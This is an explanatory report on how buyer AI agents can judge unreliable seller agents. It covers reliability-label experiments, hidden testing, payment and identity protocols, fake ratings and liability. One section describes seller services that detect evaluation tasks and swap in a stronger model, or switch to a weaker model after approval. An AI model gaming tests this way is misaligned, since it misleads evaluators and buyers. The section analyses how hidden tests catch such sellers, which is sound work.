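With six lemons, using AI is worse than deciding alone if there is no label, but better if there is one. With nine, the label helps people avoid some lemons, but deciding alone is still the better choice.

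The label raised participants' earnings more when there were fewer lemons. Over ten decisions, the average gain was 36 coins with three lemons and 24 coins with six. With nine lemons, it was only 8 coins, which could have been due to chance. Participants made better choices when they used AI with the label, but they did not use AI more often.

Without disclosure, people used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. They learned whether each decision was correct right after making it, but their estimates of the number of lemons hardly improved. Buyers of contract summaries rarely get such quick feedback, so they would probably learn even less.

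Participants earned 91 more coins over ten decisions with full disclosure than with no disclosure. Yet they handed over only 57.7% of decisions, although they could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Their caution cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. The researchers suggest that people may be overconfident, want to stay in control, or distrust AI even when they know its accuracy. Only 30 people took part in this version.

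The experiment did not test AI buyer agents, which might follow an accurate label more consistently. It also fixed prices and the number of lemons, so it could not show whether disclosure would drive bad sellers out or lead good ones to enter.

### Recognized tests, changed models and unknown answers

A test overstates quality if the seller can recognize it. Suppose a seller normally runs a model that is right 60% of the time, but uses one that is right 95% of the time whenever it suspects a test. If it recognizes half of the test tasks, its chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 right rises from 17% to about 60%. The marketplace therefore has to make test jobs look like ordinary ones, for example by altering real contracts and sending them through accounts that also make normal purchases.

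Mittal wants tests that anyone can rerun, which conflicts with keeping the tasks secret. Once an attester publishes the tasks and answers, sellers can train on them or store the answers. A marketplace could keep the tasks secret during the test and publish them afterwards, but it would need new tasks for the next seller. If each task cost $5 to prepare and served only one seller, the ten-task test would cost $50 instead of $5. Sellers can also collect a test's questions by retaking it under new names, even if the marketplace never publishes them.

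A seller can also pass a test with one product and deliver another. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied AI skills and later added code to steal passwords. One family of skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. A registry can rescan a skill whenever its code changes, but it cannot see whether a seller has switched the model running on the seller's own computers.

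Mittal's rule that a new model version cancels old evidence depends on the seller reporting the switch. Hidden tests that continue after approval can catch a seller that doesn't report it. Suppose one job in a hundred is a test, and a seller with 100 jobs a day switches to a model that is right 60% of the time. After ten days, the seller will have done ten test jobs, and there is an 83% chance that it will have got fewer than eight right. By then it will have done about 1,000 jobs and gained about $5,000 from the switch, at the $5 saved per review in the earlier example. Collecting the same evidence on a seller with only ten jobs a month would take more than eight years.

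Some services have no answer that a tester can know in advance. A marketplace can plant a notice period in a contract to test whether an agent finds it, but it cannot write an answer key for advice on whether to sign the contract. Experts could grade the advice, though this would cost more and they might disagree. Mittal concedes that when nobody can cheaply reproduce a result, buyers must again trust the attester's word.

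## What payment and identity protocols guarantee

A buyer agent can trade without tests, certificates or staked warranties, but it needs protocols, the shared technical rules by which agents find one another, prove whom they act for and pay. These rules mostly establish who is paying and with whose permission, and do little to establish whether the seller's work is any good. This section follows the planning agent from the opening example as it buys a $9 review of one supplier contract, to show where each guarantee stops.

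### Finding a seller

The agent might find the review service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which comes from Anthropic and lets a server list the tools it offers to AI models, or through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google started. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card describing its skills, exchanges messages with other agents and tracks a task until it ends. The seller writes the description in both cases, and neither format has the reliability field that Mittal proposed.

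*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), the first draft of an Ethereum standard, observed that A2A operated within organizations and that it assumed the two agents trusted each other. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, adds that MCP, A2A and x402 all assume the buyer has already chosen its seller.

Coinbase's catalog of x402 services, the Bazaar, lists a service automatically after one successful payment, which the seller can make itself. Coinbase tells buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement" and does not claim that listed services work or answer correctly. Coinbase has no procedure for removing a listing. A listing sinks in the search results when it stops receiving traffic, and becomes inactive when the service stops responding. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep buying from themselves, and a service that answers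 promptly but wrongly can stay listed as long as customers call it.

### Proving who sent the buyer

The seller doesn't know the buyer either, and a merchant that receives an order from software cannot easily tell a customer's agent from a bot testing stolen card numbers. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants tell them apart. According to VentureBeat, Visa vets an agent, admits it to a programme and issues it a signature key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* directs merchants to the rules for recognizing the signature. Visa vets only buying agents, so the buyer learns nothing about the merchant from the protocol.

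Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties each order to a person's permission. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the buyer agent carries two signed statements called mandates. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may place the order, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for it. If the person is present, they sign the final order. Otherwise, they sign limits in advance, and the agent later signs an order that must fall within them.

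Suppose the company's manager allows one contract review for at most $10. The seller signs an order for a contract review at $9, and every check passes. AP2 requires ordinary program code to run these checks because a language model on either side could be an attacker. The code checks that the order is within the manager's limits, but it doesn't check the review against the contract, so careless and careful reviewers can both pass.

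The signed order can still help with quality if it contains a promise that someone can test. If the order guarantees the correct notice period, the buyer can later prove what the seller promised. An unsigned listing is weaker evidence because the seller can rewrite it. But AP2 provides no penalty for breaking the promise. Version 0.2 explains how to verify the mandates and receipts as evidence but leaves others to resolve disputes. It also doesn't cover one buyer agent handing a purchase to another.

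### Paying for the review

If the seller is an ordinary business, the agent might check out through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* covers browsing a catalog, filling a cart, checking out and passing a payment token to the business. The business can also send updates on delivery and refunds, so the buyer agent learns when the seller considers the job done. As of May 2026, the latest version Stripe listed was dated April 17.

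Adoption of ACP has been uneven. PayPal joined as a payment provider in October 2025. According to the stablecoin company Eco, ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which introduced the protocol, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it.

x402 suits smaller purchases. Coinbase started the protocol and passed it to a foundation, which launched in April 2026 with forty member organizations. The agent requests the review, and the seller's server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment. Under version 2 of x402, a facilitator, the intermediary that submits the payment, first checks six things:

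- the payer's signature
- the payer's balance
- the amount
- the time window for the payment
- whether the payment matches the seller's stated terms
- whether a trial run of the transfer succeeds

None of these checks covers the seller's response, so a server that returns nonsense passes them all. Coinbase's facilitator also screens both wallets against US sanctions lists and other risk signals, but a law-abiding, incompetent seller passes that screening too.

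x402 has no standard procedure for what happens after payment. An individual's proposal at the IETF, the internet standards body, points out that version 2 defines three messages but no later stages such as a refund. An auditor who has only the receipts may be unable to tell whether a refund followed a real payment. x402station's *x402-signals v0.2.0* (2026) offers sellers a common format for publishing whether they delivered and how they handle refunds. Another extension has the seller sign its offer and receipt, much as AP2 does, but Coinbase's software does not turn it on by default.

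### A public record of sellers

After the purchase, the buyer can rate the seller through ERC-8004, which has three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry holds clients' ratings. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the job and loses a stake if it reports dishonestly.

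Only the first two registries are in official use. Singh reports that they have run on Ethereum since January 2026 and now run on more than twenty networks, but that the validation registry, which would test sellers' work, went back for rework. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site states that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

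That draft also required the seller's signature before a client could rate it, which would have let a seller turn away clients likely to complain. The version in use lets anyone post a rating except the agent's owner and operators, who can get around the ban by using a new wallet.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* measured the results on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
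|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first money from the same source. This method could also flag strangers who use the same exchange or wallet provider, so the true share of fakes may be lower than the share flagged. But other evidence suggests that few ratings follow real purchases. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study, about 94% of reviewers on Base made no transfer of the kind that x402 uses.

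A buyer agent that takes a plain average of these ratings is easy to mislead. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target t, an attacker needs a single rating of

(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would cut that average to zero, and the registry accepts far larger numbers. Even if buyers ignored ratings outside 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 would be enough to lift the median agent's average to 90. Adding a rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there has received 70 cents in payments.

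Agents also seldom use the registry to rate one another, according to OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which found that about 95% of roughly 34,000 agents on Ethereum had no recorded clients by June 9. Some work may leave no trace on a blockchain, and OB-David suggests that Ethereum's high fees push activity to cheaper networks such as Base.

Singh advises buyers to count only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. But a payment proves only that money moved, and most x402 payments have been between linked wallets. Ling and colleagues found that the number of payers on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 46,791 in December while the average number of payments per payer rose from 23 to 920, the opposite of the pattern new customers would have produced.

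Even a tiny fee may discourage this. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026, the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Several large groups of wallets wound down later that month, so Ling and colleagues could not separate the effect of the fee from that of the shutdowns. At Coinbase's current fee of a tenth of a cent, the 31.6 million payments to the hub described earlier would cost about $31,600, compared with the operator's actual net cost of $6,917. The same fee adds only 2% to the price of a five-cent summary.

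### What the protocols leave unproved

| | Identity | Authority to pay | Delivery | Quality | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | Seller's address and its own description | None | Seller's own report | None | None |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa has approved the buyer agent | Left to the card payment | None | None | None |
| AP2 | Signatures of both sides | Signed order or signed limits | None | None, unless the order contains a testable promise | Evidence for a dispute |
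| ACP | A business the buyer can name | Payment token | Seller's own updates | None | News of refunds |
| Cards | Cardholder, and a merchant its processor knows | Cardholder's approval | Buyer can dispute missing goods | Buyer can dispute misdescribed goods | Chargeback |
| x402 | Two wallet addresses | Payer's signature | None | None | Refund if the seller chooses |
| ERC-8004 | Token and its owner's wallet | None | None | Ratings, mostly without proof of purchase | None |

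The protocols built for agents give the seller strong proof that the buyer is authorized to pay, but they give the buyer almost no proof about the seller. Only the card system, which is decades older, gives the buyer a way to recover money for bad work.

### Who bears the loss

If the $9 review gives the wrong notice period and the company paid by card, it can ask its bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback). TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that a chargeback depends on whether the cardholder authorized the purchase. That test does not help a traveller whose agent stayed within budget but booked the wrong flight.

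However, TinyFish's description omits card rules that matter for lemons problems. Buyers can also dispute goods that never arrived or did not match their description. A buyer could dispute the wrong notice period as misdescribed work if the seller had promised accuracy. The traveller has no such claim over the badly chosen flight and bears the loss, because the airline sold exactly what it described.

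The seller normally repays a successful chargeback. If the seller has disappeared, its payment processor usually takes the loss. But buyers generally have about 120 days to start a dispute, and the company may not discover for a year that a notice period is wrong.

A company that pays a deceptive seller through x402 bears the loss unless the seller volunteers a refund. Coinbase says its standard x402 payments are irreversible, which protects sellers from fraudulent reversals and "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". Its software lets a buyer cap each payment and the total over a period, which limits how much a deceptive seller can take.

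Processors often charge a fixed fee of tens of cents per card payment, so cards suit the $9 review but not the five-cent summary. Buyers of the cheapest services are therefore the most likely to use payments that nobody can reverse.

The company could also take legal action. Courts have so far held people and firms responsible for their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. By the tribunal's reasoning, a vendor would be responsible for its seller agent's false claims.

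Buyers are also bound by the contracts their software makes. Nearly all US states have adopted a uniform law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2020, Singapore's highest court upheld automated cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when deciding whether one side had exploited a mistake. A company is therefore unlikely to escape a contract just because its agent made a bad bargain, but it may have a claim if the seller misled the agent.

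None of these cases involved language models on both sides. Payment rules also have gaps. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* warns that liability becomes unclear when an agent starts the payment, because existing US rules on electronic transfers assume a human payer. Those rules protect consumers, so a company that buys a contract review would have to rely mainly on its contract with the seller, and that contract may disclaim the review's accuracy.

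According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an earlier version of AP2 included an illustrative table meant to assign each loss in advance to a user, a merchant or a card issuer. The table covered bad choices by the agent, sellers that failed to deliver and stolen accounts. Such a table could guide companies that adopt the protocol, but it would not bind a court.

### Who has a reason to screen sellers

Whoever bears the loss has a reason to check sellers in advance. A card processor may have to cover chargebacks if a merchant vanishes, so it wants to know that the merchant exists, can repay buyers and attracts few disputes. It gains nothing by finding mistakes that buyers never notice, so it screens for likely complaints more than for quality.

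With x402, buyers have the most reason to screen sellers, but each has too little at stake to pay for the $5 hidden test described earlier. Together, 1,000 buyers who each spend 50 cents with the same seller have $500 at stake. A marketplace that had promised them refunds would gain from running the test even if only one seller in ten was a cheat.

The x402 facilitator has made no such promise, and it earns the same fee whether a sale is good or bad. Buyers could split the cost of a test, but each would rather wait for someone else to pay for it and publish the result.

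A marketplace can also shift the loss back to sellers by making them reimburse it for refunds. It then has less reason to screen established sellers, which can pay, than to screen newcomers, which may disappear.

### Closed marketplaces and open networks

A closed marketplace decides which sellers to admit, and it can expel them and refund their buyers. An open network such as x402 with ERC-8004 admits anyone, and nobody can expel a seller from the whole network. Which one serves buyers better depends on how much fraud the open network has and how much the closed marketplace charges.

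Suppose honest sellers need $7 for a contract review that is worth $10 to the buyer. On an open network where one purchase in five is worthless, a buyer who pays $7 each time gains $1 on average. A closed marketplace that kept out all bad work could add a $2 commission and leave the buyer equally well off. If only one purchase in twenty on the open network were worthless, the buyer would gain $2.50 there on average, and the marketplace could add a commission of only 50 cents.

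A closed marketplace can charge more when there is more fraud outside it, so its owner has little reason to help reduce fraud on open networks. The owner also gains power over sellers, because they lose their ratings if they leave. It could use that power to raise fees or to exclude a newcomer that competes with its own agents.

Open networks have powerful intermediaries too. Ling and colleagues found that, on the Base and Solana blockchains, one facilitator handled 64% and 68% of x402 payments, respectively. But anyone can set up a competing facilitator, which limits how much the largest ones can charge.

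Buyers can also keep their own lists of approved sellers within an open network. Coinbase's spending controls can restrict an agent to approved payees, so a company could vet twenty suppliers and pay them through x402 without a marketplace's commission. A new supplier would then have to win approval from each company separately. *AgentValve* proposes a more flexible limit based on how much trust honest agents extend to each part of the network. A cheat does not increase that trust by adding identities to its own part.

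Sellers would depend less on a closed marketplace if they could take their ratings with them when they left. ERC-8004 makes this possible among services that read the same blockchain, because the ratings are attached to the agent's token. But the owner can sell the token, and Singh warns that the ratings go with it. In the earlier example, the review service that switched to a weaker model saved $500 before its lifetime score fell much. A cheat could therefore pay several hundred dollars for a well-rated token and still profit.
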